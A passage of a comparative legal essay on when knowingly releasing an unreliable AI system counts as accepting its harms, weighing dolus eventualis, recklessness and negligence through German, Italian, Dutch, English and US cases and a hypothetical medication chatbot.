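# When does knowingly deploying an unreliable AI system amount to accepting its harms?

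## What are the law's levels of fault, and why do they matter for AI?

A fault level is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that a court must find before it can blame or punish someone for a harm. Lawyers usually rank these levels. The highest applies to someone who wanted the harm, and the lowest to someone who must pay for it despite having done nothing wrong. Criminal law and the law of civil wrongs (tort) both rank fault this way, but they draw the lines between levels in different places, and so do different countries.

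The levels of fault matter for artificial intelligence because AI companies measure how often their systems fail. Before release, they run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how often it goes wrong. An evaluation can produce an error rate (the share of uses or test cases that end in a wrong or harmful output) and a jailbreak rate (the share of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards that succeed). These rates are rarely zero. A deployer is anyone who puts an AI system into use or releases it to others, including a developer that releases its own model. A deployer that reads these rates and goes ahead has foreseen that some harm is possible, and a court may later have to decide which level of fault applies to that decision.

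### From purpose down to strict liability

The clearest definitions of fault are in the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, drafted for US states to adapt. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Many states adapted the Code, and New York's current definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, stay close to its wording.

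A person causes a result *purposely* when causing it is their conscious object, however unlikely the result is. Other legal systems call this direct intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but who still hits his target intentionally if the shot lands.

A person causes a result *knowingly* when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. The standard example is someone who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance but would be happy for the passengers to survive. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and a jury may find it only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated that. The Code also covers wilful blindness, where someone deliberately avoids confirming what they suspect. A person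 who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist.

American tort law counts both purpose and knowledge as intent. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, which courts are free to follow. *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?* (Simons, 2006) explains that under section 1 of the Restatement, a person intends a consequence if they have the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain to result. The *Model Penal Code* uses "intentionally" only for purpose. So on the same facts, a civil court could find that a company intended an injury when a criminal court could not.

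The civil-law countries of continental Europe and the common-law countries differ on how to classify fault when a person is less than certain that harm will result. German law extends intent to cases where the person foresees a harm as possible and accepts it if it comes, which lawyers call dolus eventualis. Germany's statute doesn't define the term, so the courts developed a definition. Switzerland put it in Article 12 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), under which a person who regards the result as possible and accepts it acts wilfully.

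The best-known German case concerns a street race. In early 2016 two men raced through central Berlin at night. One of them ran a red light at 160 km/h or more, entered a junction he couldn't see into, and killed the driver of a car crossing on green. He had no wish to kill anybody, and he argued that a crash would have made him lose the race. The Berlin court still convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life in prison. Germany's constitutional court, the BVerfG (2022), declined to take up his complaint. Holger Mann, the decision's editor, summarised the settled test in the headnotes. The offender must recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote consequence. He must also approve of it, or at least resign himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if he is indifferent to the death or would rather it didn't happen. German judges call this *billigend in Kauf nehmen*, approvingly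 accepting the result.

Just below that is conscious negligence. The person also sees that the harm is possible, but doesn't agree to it and trusts, seriously and not just vaguely, that it won't happen. According to a Federal Court of Justice ruling reported in the journal HRRS, that trust has to rest on facts, not mere hope. The two levels differ in the person's attitude to a risk they have noticed.

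The common law has no separate level of fault for that attitude. Its next level is recklessness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The word "unjustifiable" is an important limit. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter, who explains that someone with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless.

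England's present test for recklessness comes from *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable man, with no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the convictions. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges thought that failing to notice a risk might show stupidity or lack of imagination, but that neither should expose anyone to conviction for a serious crime. E-lawresources' *R v G & R* reproduces the test they adopted, under which a person is reckless about a result when they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known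 to them, to take that risk.

The English test does not require the risk to be "substantial". Australian law varies by state. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, South Australia requires awareness of a substantial risk for certain offences, while Queensland and Tasmania have no statutory definition of recklessness.

In tort, section 2 of the Restatement (Third) sets two conditions for recklessness. First, the person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in their position. Second, the precaution that would remove or reduce the risk must be so small a burden relative to the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. A person who never noticed the danger can meet the first condition, but would not be reckless under *R v G*, which governs criminal damage. The second condition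 sets no minimum size of risk, so on its face even a modest risk could qualify if the precaution were easy enough.

Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk. Civil lawyers call it unconscious negligence when the person didn't notice. Tort law requires no particular state of mind for negligence, but criminal law usually requires more. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the failure to perceive the risk must itself be a gross deviation from reasonable care. This is close to what other rules call gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care.

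Strict liability requires no fault, only a harm that the defendant caused in circumstances the rule covers. American product liability law applies it to manufacturing defects. Its defenders still appeal to something like fault. Simons quotes a comment in the products Restatement that manufacturers choose their level of quality control knowing that a predictable number of flawed products will get through, so the resulting injuries involve "an element of deliberation."

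| What the person had in mind | German and Swiss criminal law | *Model Penal Code* | English criminal law | US tort law, Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the harm | Direct intent | Purposely | Direct intent | Intent |
| Knows the harm is practically certain | Direct intent | Knowingly | Oblique intent | Intent (substantial certainty) |
| Sees the harm as possible and accepts it | **Dolus eventualis** | **Recklessly**, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | **Reckless**, if taking the risk is unreasonable | **Reckless**, if a light precaution would have cut the risk |
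| Sees the harm as possible but seriously trusts it won't happen | **Conscious negligence** | **Recklessly**, on the same conditions | **Reckless**, on the same condition | **Reckless**, on the same condition |
| Misses a risk that a careful person would notice | Unconscious negligence | Negligently, if a gross deviation | Negligence, not recklessness | Negligence; reckless if the known facts made the risk obvious and a light precaution would have cut it |
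| Anything, including all due care | Strict liability, mostly outside criminal law | Absolute liability, mainly for minor offences | Strict liability | Strict liability |

Common-law recklessness thus covers dolus eventualis and much of conscious negligence. It excludes conscious negligence where the risk was too small or the departure from proper conduct too slight. If a manager sees that a product may injure people but sincerely trusts a safety filter to prevent it, German law does not treat the manager as acting with intent, provided the trust has a factual basis. In New York or London, that trust is not a defence in itself, because awareness of the risk is enough if the risk is also unjustifiable or unreasonable. Trust helps there only indirectly, by making the risk look more reasonable or, in extreme cases, by leaving the manager unaware of it.

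The ladder's progression from negligence up to intentional tort is also not always accurate, as Henderson and Twerski (2001) argue in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*. A passer-by who sets a stranger's broken arm without consent has intended the contact and may have committed a battery, even if they meant to help. The ordering mostly holds for serious physical injury, which is the main worry with AI products.

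### What turns on the level

First, the level of fault affects which crime was committed. In many legal systems, killing someone intentionally is murder and killing someone recklessly is manslaughter. The difference was even greater for the Berlin driver, because German law punishes ordinary negligent killing with at most five years in prison.

The level of fault often determines whether there was a crime at all. Under section 15 of Germany's *Criminal Code*, only intentional conduct is criminal unless a statute expressly covers negligence. The *Model Penal Code* has a lower default. If an offence doesn't specify a level of fault, recklessness is enough but negligence isn't. A deployer who foresaw a harm but trusted it wouldn't happen could therefore commit no offence under a German provision limited to intent, but be guilty under an American provision on the same subject that doesn't specify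 a level of fault.

In civil suits, the level of fault can decide whether the victim has a claim. In Massachusetts, for example, a patient harmed by a generic drug must show recklessness to sue the brand-name company that controls the label. The level of fault also affects how much the defendant pays. Simons notes that under the Restatement, people who cause physical harm intentionally or recklessly are liable for a broader range of consequences than people who cause it negligently.

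Punitive damages, which are money awarded above the victim's loss to punish especially blameworthy conduct, usually require more than negligence. According to the law firm Shouse Law, California allows them only where the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud to a "clear and convincing" standard. Recklessness qualifies if the defendant behaved despicably and knowingly disregarded other people's safety. A motive to save money can raise the level of fault. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* quotes a California appeal court, in a case about a care facility accused of understaffing, as saying that a jury may regard knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs as different in kind from simple negligence.

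Liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended, so proving intent can leave the plaintiff with an uninsured defendant. One possible reform that Simons lists is to use separate standards of intent for tort liability and for side rules such as the insurance exclusion.

Contractual waivers and liability caps also protect a party only up to a certain level of fault. In *Lynam v. Blue Diamond LLC* (2016), a Delaware Superior Court case about a motocross track, the plaintiffs agreed that they had waived any negligence claim but argued that they had never released the track from liability for recklessness. Under German civil law, a party cannot exclude liability in advance for its own intentional conduct. An AI company that relies on its terms of service therefore has reason to care whether its conduct counts as negligent, reckless or intentional.

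### Whose state of mind?

The law's levels of fault don't apply to an AI system itself. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin observe that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on the program's intentions, people could escape it by using a program. Ayres and Balkin therefore treat the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system as the responsible parties.

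Criminal law reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. Ashton points out that an algorithm lacks legal personhood and so cannot commit a crime. A person who deliberately uses one to commit a crime is guilty, as with any other tool. But if nobody intended the crime, prosecutors can't treat the owner as an accessory, because an accessory has to assist someone else's crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American practitioners, describes this as a potential accountability gap, with real victims and no obvious person to punish. It identifies recklessness as one way prosecutors might close the gap, which means looking for fault in the deployer's own decision.

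Ayres and Balkin would mostly replace inquiries into anyone's state of mind with objective standards, such as reasonable care, strict liability, or a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. These standards are attractive for compensation, since an injured user needn't prove what an executive was thinking. They work much less well for serious crime. English law once had a similar presumption, that a killer intended the natural consequences of his act, but soon abandoned it, as Ashton recounts, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Courts still have to work out what particular people knew and how they regarded it when a prison sentence depends on the level of fault, and often when punitive damages do.

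The timing of a deployer's knowledge also matters. The German *Criminal Code* ties intention to what the offender knew at the time of the offence. For a deployer, the obvious moment is the decision to release the system, though each later decision to keep a failing system running could also count.

A hypothetical firm plans to release a chatbot that gives advice about medication. In tests, the chatbot gave 4 dangerous answers in 20,000 conversations. The firm expects 10 million conversations a month, and about 1 dangerous answer in 200 causes serious injury.

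## How do courts tell acceptance of a harm from misplaced confidence?

On those figures, the firm should expect about 2,000 dangerous answers and 10 serious injuries a month, so its managers can hardly claim they never thought of the danger. Suppose they add a filter that blocks advice about doses. They release the chatbot without time to test the filter properly, but say they believe it works. A patient follows a bad answer and dies. In Germany or Italy, a charge of intentional killing would depend on whether the managers seriously trusted the filter or had resigned themselves to some deaths for the sake of the launch.

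Their lawyers will say they trusted the filter. Judges can't directly observe what a manager believed, so they need an account of what acceptance is and outward signs of it.

### What acceptance might consist of

German scholars disagree about whether intent requires an attitude or only knowledge. *Der Vorstellungsinhalt des dolus eventualis* (Puppe 1991) opens with this dispute and a passage from 1635 by the Saxon jurist Benedict Carpzov. He wrote that a man who strikes with a sword, meaning only to wound, still has the mind of a killer, because he knows or ought to know that nobody can decide in advance how severe a sword wound will be.

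Modern theories in this line make intent depend on how likely the person thought the harm was. Some scholars require only that the person saw a concrete possibility of harm, while others require that they thought it probable. For Puppe, intent depends on the kind of danger the person recognised. If the danger was so great that a sensible person would take the risk only if willing to see the harm happen, the person acted with intent, even if they privately hoped it would not happen. The managers' faith in their filter would then matter only if it changed the danger they saw.

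German courts do require an attitude of approving acceptance, which they found in the Berlin driver. In BGH (2001), Germany's Federal Court of Justice classed a death as negligent killing in a case about the supervision of dangerous dogs. A person can therefore knowingly keep something dangerous, and supervise it badly, without accepting that it will kill.

Some scholars hold that a person intends a side effect if they don't care whether it happens. Under this indifference theory, a manager who dreads the deaths but has budgeted for them would not have intended them, which seems too lenient. Many scholars therefore prefer to ask whether the person took the possibility seriously, reckoned with it and went ahead anyway. By that test, the manager acted with intent despite the dread. Armin Kaufmann, a German criminal lawyer, looked at conduct instead. He held that a person who actively tries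 to prevent a harm does not intend it, provided they believe their precautions have a real chance of working.

Reinhard Frank, another German jurist, proposed the best-known test. *Dolo eventuale (quadro sinottico)*, an Italian overview of the doctrine, describes it as a counterfactual. A person who saw the harm as possible or probable accepted it if they would still have acted had they seen it as certain or highly probable. Otherwise, they were consciously negligent. Frank warned that the judge has to take the person's character into account when applying the test.

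Frank's test is partly right, since a person who would have gone ahead even if certain of the harm has ranked their goal above it. The test fails when the harm would defeat the goal. In a classic example, a man at a fair bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand, knowing that he may hit her. He wouldn't fire if he were certain to hit her, because he would lose the bet. Under Frank's test, he therefore lacks intent, although he risked her safety for money.

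### The leather strap and the street race

In the leading German case, from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They first meant to choke him unconscious with a leather strap, but realised this might kill him and decided to knock him out with a sandbag instead. During the robbery the sandbag burst and the victim fought back. The robbers then used the strap, which they had brought along. When the victim stopped moving they tried to revive him, but he was dead.

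The Federal Court of Justice upheld the robbers' convictions for murder because they had resigned themselves to a death they didn't want. They had earlier rejected the strap as too dangerous, so they could not plausibly claim to have trusted that it was safe.

German judges also limit how far a defendant can rely on having trusted that no one would die. A different BGH (2001) judgment concerned an arsonist who set a fire at the foot of a wooden staircase in an open stairwell. Under that judgment, judges should usually reject a claim of trust if the defendant pictured events coming so close to a death that only luck could prevent it. Even so, Dova (2015) describes the court's long-settled tendency to narrow intent in homicide cases by insisting on the element of will. The reasoning is that people have a strong inhibition against killing, so judges shouldn't infer acceptance from danger alone.

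This is partly why the Berlin street race case was controversial. A trial court convicted both drivers of murder in 2017, and the Federal Court of Justice quashed the verdict in 2018. On the trial court's findings, the drivers had accepted a death only as they entered the junction, when neither could avoid the crash any longer. That was too late, because a person has to accept the harm while they can still prevent it. The Federal Court also objected that the trial court had assumed, without evidence, that the drivers felt safe in their cars. This mattered because a driver who fears for his own life has a reason to trust that there will be no crash.

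At the retrial, the court found that the driver who hit the other car had already accepted a fatal collision while he could still have stopped. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction in 2020. It agreed that he had foreseen the front of his car striking the side of another, a crash much more dangerous for the other driver than for him. His argument that a crash would have lost him the race has the same structure as the bet at the fair, and the court rejected it. The Federal Court quashed the second driver's murder conviction because there was no proof that the two had decided together to kill, and a third trial convicted him of attempted murder.

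Italian courts had treated a similar driver more leniently. After a quarrel with his girlfriend, a man with no valid licence drove fast through heavy city traffic, ran a red light and killed a couple on a motorbike. The trial court found dolus eventualis, but the appeal court found conscious negligence, and Italy's highest court upheld that finding in 2010. The judges found it hard to reconcile his first words after the crash, "Oh God, I've killed them", with his having accepted the deaths. They also feared that if knowingly creating a danger were enough for intent, any driver who ran a red light in traffic and killed someone would be an intentional killer.

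### The ThyssenKrupp fire

The case closest to a company's release decision is also Italian. In December 2007 a fire killed seven workers at a ThyssenKrupp steel plant in Turin. According to the Corte di Cassazione's *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), a steel strip had rubbed against the frame of a processing line for several minutes, throwing off sparks that lit oil and oil-soaked paper on the floor. The workers went towards the flames with short-range extinguishers. Then a hose full of high-pressure hydraulic oil failed, and the oil sprayed into the air and ignited in a cloud that spread 12 metres. The hydrants didn't have enough pressure. Inspectors later found 116 irregularities.

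The company was closing the plant and moving its equipment to Terni, in central Italy. A year and a half earlier, fire had destroyed another of the group's plants. The group then made fire prevention an absolute priority and set aside special funds. Engineers working for its insurer recommended an automatic system to detect and put out fires on the Turin line. The chief executive, who was personally responsible for workplace safety, postponed the spending to the next financial year, and then until after the move.

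In 2011 the trial court convicted him of intentional homicide and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. It found that he knew the plant was deteriorating, knew about flash fires and had put the company's money ahead of the workers' lives. He said he had relied on a fire system in the pump room and on the skill of his staff. The judges accepted that he hoped nothing would happen, but held that hope rules out intent only if it is reasonable. They found no reasonable basis for his.

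The appeal court reduced the conviction to negligent homicide, aggravated by foresight. It compared what the defendant stood to gain with what he stood to lose. He was trying to save money, or at least to keep it for use in Terni. A serious fire would have defeated that goal by destroying the equipment, stopping production, bringing large compensation claims and damaging the company's reputation. The judges thought it inconceivable that an experienced businessman had accepted such a fire. They found it more plausible that he trusted the workers to keep putting out the small fires that broke out almost every day, as they always had. The judges called this trust hugely imprudent and therefore treated it as negligence.

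*Dolo eventuale (quadro sinottico)* notes that the trial and appeal courts both referred to Frank's test but reached opposite results. Before the Corte di Cassazione, the prosecutor objected that the test replaces the real decision to run a risk with an imaginary decision to cause a death. He added that it would make dolus eventualis impossible in workplace safety cases, because no saving is worth a life and hardly any manager would admit that they would have gone ahead if they had been certain someone would die.

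The Corte di Cassazione (2016) later recalled that its ordinary chambers had interpreted the boundary between intent and negligence inconsistently, so the case went to the joint sections, the enlarged panel that settles such conflicts. The joint sections rejected the prosecutor's appeal on this point and regarded "acceptance of the risk" as one of the most abused and unclear phrases in the field. Knowing about a danger and managing it badly is typical of negligence. Intent requires the person to have clearly pictured the specific harm, weighed it against their goal and chosen to act even if that harm resulted.

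The joint sections also widened conscious negligence. On an older theory, a person is consciously negligent only if they have convinced themselves that the harm won't happen, and anyone who acts in unresolved doubt has intent. The joint sections thought this unrealistic because people often see a danger, never settle what they think about it and carry on out of carelessness. Doubt may be evidence of acceptance, but it isn't enough to establish it. This matters for companies, where a test result can circulate for weeks without anybody deciding what it means.

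To help judges reconstruct the decision, the joint sections listed the following indicators and left the list open.

| Indicator | How it bears on acceptance |
|---|---|
| The act itself | Matters mostly in violent crime: the weapon, the number of blows, where they land |
| Departure from the standard of care | The more extreme it is, the more room there is for intent |
| Character, history and experience | A knife-thrower's long practice supports his confidence; a woman who passed on HIV after her husband had died of AIDS knew what she risked |
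| Duration and repetition | Long, considered conduct suggests acceptance; a sudden stunt suggests negligence |
| Conduct afterwards | Spontaneous rescue suggests negligence; fleeing at any cost suggests acceptance |
| Purpose | The harm has to make sense as a price of the goal |
| Probability | Judges look at it as the person saw it, and can seldom measure it |
| Consequences for the person | Someone whom the harm would also hurt probably didn't accept it |
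| Lawful or unlawful setting | A lawful activity makes an honest mistake more plausible |
| The route to hope | Hope itself counts for little, but the reasons for it can help explain the decision |
| Frank's test | Practically decisive, but only where reliable evidence gives a confident answer |

The joint sections relied mainly on purpose and character, rather than scoring the chief executive on each of these. They adopted the appeal court's view of price, and they doubted that a senior manager would knowingly defy the group's campaign against fire and accept another disaster like the earlier one. They also gave weight to the fact that the plant's director had it cleaned up before the chief executive's visits, which gave him a false picture and made his faith in the workers easier to believe. They held that judges must choose negligence where the evidence leaves real doubt. After a resentencing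 and the 2016 appeal, his sentence stood at nine years and eight months.

Cappellini (2015) criticises the court's decision on the facts, with some justification. Several of the court's own indicators pointed towards acceptance. The delay was long and deliberate, the departure from safety rules was extreme, and the earlier fire had provided experience of the danger. The defendant had stopped visiting Turin about three months before the fire, so the staged visits explain only part of his confidence. The group's campaign makes defiance less likely, but it also shows that he knew exactly what he was postponing.

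The Italian judges' reasoning about what the executive stood to lose is even harder to reconcile with the Berlin case. Both the driver and the chief executive would have lost by the harm they risked. The German judges believed that a man absorbed in a race could stake everything on getting through, but the Italian judges could not believe the same of an experienced executive. Yet a rational executive can also gamble, taking a small chance of disaster in exchange for a sure saving. The fact that he would lose more in a disaster than he saved shows that he wouldn't have chosen a certain disaster, but it is little evidence of whether he had reconciled himself to the chance of one.

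Cappellini nevertheless found that courts were beginning, though laboriously, to build a practice around the indicators. Spina (2019) discusses a later trial judgment that used five of them and then seemed to add a sixth by quoting a precedent that echoes Frank's test. Judges evidently feel free to choose which indicators they use, which makes results hard to predict.

### Releasing a chatbot after a bad test

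Suppose the firm's own rules allow at most 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, and its chatbot gave 1 in 5,000, twenty times the limit. Releasing it anyway is a serious *departure from safety rules*, and the rule makes it harder for the managers to say they thought the result was acceptable. This would strengthen a case for acceptance but not prove it. The Turin plant had 116 irregularities, and the court still found no intent. Selling a chatbot is also a lawful business, which favours the managers.

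*Repetition* counts for more when each new decision follows new information. One rushed launch looks like poor judgment, but a firm that sees its chatbot fail three tests in a row, discusses each result and then launches it has had plenty of time to picture the harm. Yet the Turin chief executive postponed the spending twice and seems to have avoided a finding of acceptance because workers had put out a series of small fires. A firm could make a similar argument if earlier versions had tested badly and nobody had been hurt. That argument fails once the firm learns of the first injury and leaves the chatbot running.

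A commercial motive proves little, since nearly every release has one. The distinction depends on whether the managers were willing to accept injuries to reach their goal. If they write "we think the filter will hold, and we can't miss the launch date", that is evidence of misplaced confidence. If they compare the expected compensation for ten injured patients a month with a month's lost revenue, and recommend launching, their memo is very close to an answer to Frank's question, because they have assumed the injuries will happen and decided to go ahead.

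The *cost to the company itself* helped the chief executive in Turin because a fire would have ruined the plant he was trying to save money on. AI companies often can't make this argument. A chatbot's bad answer about medication injures a stranger, perhaps without anyone tracing the injury to the chatbot, and the company keeps operating. If the company expects the injuries to cost it less than a delay, harm to others is compatible with its plan. The argument is stronger where one bad incident could close the business, though the Berlin driver's case shows that a German court may reject it even then.

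*Steps taken to avoid the harm* are probably the best evidence of real confidence, because they take money or effort and the firm takes them before anyone knows the outcome. The joint sections gave them no separate heading, but they mattered in the driving cases. One man drove the wrong way down an Italian motorway at very high speed for about ten minutes and killed four people. His failure to try any manoeuvre that might have avoided a crash counted most towards intent. For the chatbot, much depends on what the firm knew about its filter. If tests showed that it caught 99% of dangerous answers, the expected number of serious injuries would drop from ten a month to about one every ten months, and the managers' trust would have a basis in fact. An untested filter would give their trust much less support. If the filter failed its test and they released the chatbot anyway, they are in the position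 of the robbers who fell back on the strap, because their precaution proves that they knew of the danger.

*Conduct afterwards* is weaker evidence, because the court must infer from it what the managers were thinking earlier. Withdrawing the chatbot at once and warning its users suggests that the death surprised them. Hiding the test results suggests that it did not, although people also hide evidence of negligence. The robbers in the strap case tried to revive their victim but were still convicted of murder.

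A prosecutor would probably fail to prove acceptance against a firm that had a tested filter and no record of weighing injuries against profit. Writing on AI tends to assume this. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on negligence by the person behind the machine. Confidence that rules out intent may not be a defense to a charge of negligence. Gaakeer, in *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*, describes a Dutch coach driver who stopped at a bike crossing for a mother and her five-year-old son. The mother reached the other side and made a gesture, which the driver took to mean that the boy was across too. He drove on and killed the boy, who had fallen on the crossing. Three levels of court held that the driver's reading of the gesture was irrelevant, though Gaakeer argues that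 it mattered a good deal.

### Should the common law ask about acceptance?

English and American juries can convict the managers of recklessness without deciding whether they accepted the harm or were wrongly confident it wouldn't happen, since awareness of an unjustifiable risk is enough. Attitude does matter for the most serious charges. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless killing becomes murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. But the Code has no general level of fault for accepting a harm.

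Alan Michaels, an American law professor, argued in *Acceptance: The Missing Mental State* (1998) that it should. Under his definition, which is close to Frank's test, a person accepts a harm if they are reckless about it and would have acted even if they had known it would happen. Michaels considered such a person as blameworthy as one who acts knowingly. Suppose two managers each believe a release carries a 10% chance of killing someone. If the death were certain, one would cancel and the other would go ahead. Both are reckless under American law. But the second has the same priorities as someone who releases a product knowing it will kill, and differs only in having less information.

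That is a real moral difference, and it's odd that the law has no name for it. One worry is that the second manager would be punished for a choice that never arose. The joint sections answered the same complaint about Frank's test by saying, correctly, that criminal law regularly relies on hypothetical judgments. The bet at the fair is a bigger problem, because Michaels's definition leaves out people who gamble with others' safety for a goal that the harm would defeat. The Turin judgment suggests that many executives would fit that description.

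The usual objection to any test of acceptance, that nobody can observe it, is weaker for companies than for drivers. A driver decides in seconds and leaves physical evidence such as skid marks, while a company produces drafts, risk assessments and minutes. But a company can also write its minutes with a future trial in mind, and managers who know that confidence is a defence have a strong incentive to record it, whether or not they feel it.

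A related objection is that the test favors optimists. A manager who reads the results honestly and admits that patients may die is more likely to be found to have acted with intent than a colleague who insists, without evidence, that the filter will work. German courts reduce this problem by requiring trust to rest on facts. The Italian courts do less, since they counted the chief executive's trust in his favor even though they thought it hugely imprudent. A recklessness standard avoids most of the problem because both managers know of the risk, although it would not cover an optimist who had truly stopped believing there was any risk.

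The objections would matter less in America than in Germany, because Michaels would add acceptance as a category above recklessness and leave recklessness in place. A jury that couldn't tell whether the managers had accepted the deaths could still convict them of recklessness. A German court with the same doubt could convict them only of negligence, and only if the offence covers it.

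## How likely must the harm be?

Accepting a harm, or recklessly disregarding it, requires some risk of that harm, and courts have to decide how much risk is enough. A patient who uses the medication chatbot once has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of serious injury, but if a court may add together a month's conversations, an injury to somebody is nearly certain. Most decided cases concern a single victim, so their figures compare best with the risk from a single use.

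Judges seldom have a figure for how likely the harm was. Nobody knows the odds that a particular driver will hit someone at a particular junction. The exceptions are cases where doctors had measured the risk, or where anyone could work it out by counting the chambers in a revolver. An AI evaluation produces a similar figure, so these cases are more relevant to AI companies than the driving cases.

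### Measured risks and the considerable-chance test

In 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a man who knew he had HIV and had unprotected sex without telling his partners. The risk of infection from a single contact was about 1% or less. The court still found dolus eventualis as to injury, though not as to death. It reasoned that any one contact could be the one that transmits the virus, so each contact carried the full risk of infection.

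That reasoning sets almost no minimum probability, because it applies to every risk above zero. Any conversation with the medication chatbot could also be the one that injures someone. German courts exclude entirely remote consequences, but above that low threshold they decide the case by the person's attitude.

Dutch courts set a higher bar, requiring that a person knowingly accept a considerable chance that the harm will occur. This is called *voorwaardelijk opzet*, the Dutch form of dolus eventualis. *Kroniek Materieel strafrecht* (Grijsen, de Jonge and colleagues, 2015) explains that a court must establish the chance, the defendant's awareness of it and their acceptance of it. Proof of the first two doesn't establish the third. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected an appeal court's reasoning about a man who had thrown a beer glass at someone's face, because it wasn't enough that a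 glass is quite likely to slip out of the hand and that he knew this.

The leading Dutch case also concerned HIV. In 1999 a man who knew he had the virus had unprotected sex with a teenager and didn't tell him. According to Cleerdin & Hamer Advocaten's *Onbeschermde seks en opzet* (2023), the Supreme Court first ruled on the case in March 2003 and rejected conditional intent on a charge of attempted manslaughter. As quoted in De Jong's *Boekbespreking* (2019), the court said there is no reason to make the meaning of "considerable chance" depend on the nature of the result. The required chance is therefore the same whether the result is a death or a broken window.

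A second appeal court then convicted the man of attempting to cause serious injury. A medical expert had told it that the chance of infection was 1 in 200 or 1 in 300 per act, and about 1 in 500 for the particular act in the case. The expert also said doctors regard a chance of 1 in 200 or 300 as large. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2005) quashed this conviction too. It found that the man had created a danger, but that the evidence didn't show a considerable chance of infection by the standards of general experience. The judges said unusual circumstances that raised the risk could change the result. They left the legislature to decide whether merely exposing someone to the danger should be a crime.

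The case gave defence lawyers a reason to bring statistics to court. One lawyer did so when defending a member of a group who had attacked a football linesman, Richard Nieuwenhuizen, who later died. He calculated that an unarmed assault kills about 1 victim in 11,400, and asked the court to hear a statistician. The appeal court refused in 2013. It held that no legal rule bound it to a statistical calculation and that the approach in the HIV cases wasn't suitable for general use. The attackers had kicked the linesman in the head and neck with studded boots while he lay on the ground, and the court held that general experience was enough to show a considerable chance of death. When Grijsen and colleagues wrote, the Supreme Court had not yet reviewed the decision.

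The Supreme Court restated its test in 2018, in the case of a man who had let three of his father's dogs run loose in a fenced exercise area, knowing from an earlier incident that they could cause trouble around other dogs. They jumped the fence and bit another dog so badly that its owner had it put down. The court's advocate general, who advises it on how to decide, wanted to lower the test from a "considerable" chance to a "real" one. According to Nan (2018), in *Kroniek van het straf(proces)recht*, the advocate general also thought these facts fell short, because nobody had established how high the fence was. The Supreme Court kept the word "considerable" and upheld the finding of intent. It explained that a considerable chance means a real, not unlikely possibility in the circumstances, and that its older case law had meant much the same by a chance that was not imaginary. It declined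 to give a percentage, either in general or for any type of offence.

"Not unlikely" seems to require a considerably higher probability than "not imaginary", but the court treated them as equivalent. A trial judge could use the first phrase to acquit and the second to convict on the same evidence. Nan still thinks nobody should read the ruling as lowering the threshold.

The "considerable chance" standard is also meant to be objective, so it doesn't depend on the defendant's own estimate. This leaves open which facts count. In a 2010 case, a man who had threatened someone went to the victim's home, knocked, waited ten seconds and fired two shots through the bottom of the front door. The Supreme Court found no considerable chance of death, because the victim was in a bedroom out of the line of fire. De Jong agrees with the criticism that the gunman couldn't have known this. The same problem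 could arise if a firm released a chatbot after a test showed that it often gave dangerous answers, and the test later turned out to have overstated the danger. Under the 2010 reasoning, the firm might escape a finding of intent through luck.

### The revolver and the ski slope

American courts have found serious fault where the risk was much higher than in the HIV cases, but they haven't treated such high risks as a minimum. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1946), a 17-year-old put one cartridge in a revolver and suggested a game of "Russian poker" to a 13-year-old friend. He held the gun to the friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull and killed the friend. The defendant said he had loaded the chamber next to the firing position and hadn't expected the gun to fire. The court upheld his conviction for second-degree murder,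 which required malice but no intention to kill. It described the consequences as "at least sixty per cent certain".

The opinion doesn't show the calculation, but it describes a game played with five chambers. With one bullet in five chambers and no spin between pulls, the chance that the gun fires within three pulls is 3/5, or 60%. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the chance is 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%. Without spinning, the third pull, which killed the boy, had only a 1 in 3 chance of firing the gun, because the first two pulls had ruled out two chambers. The 60% figure therefore depends on treating the three pulls as one act.

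In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court directly addressed whether there is a minimum probability of harm. A ski-lift worker trained as a racer skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, out of control, and killed a man crossing below. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain. Two lower courts dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter, and one held that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not.

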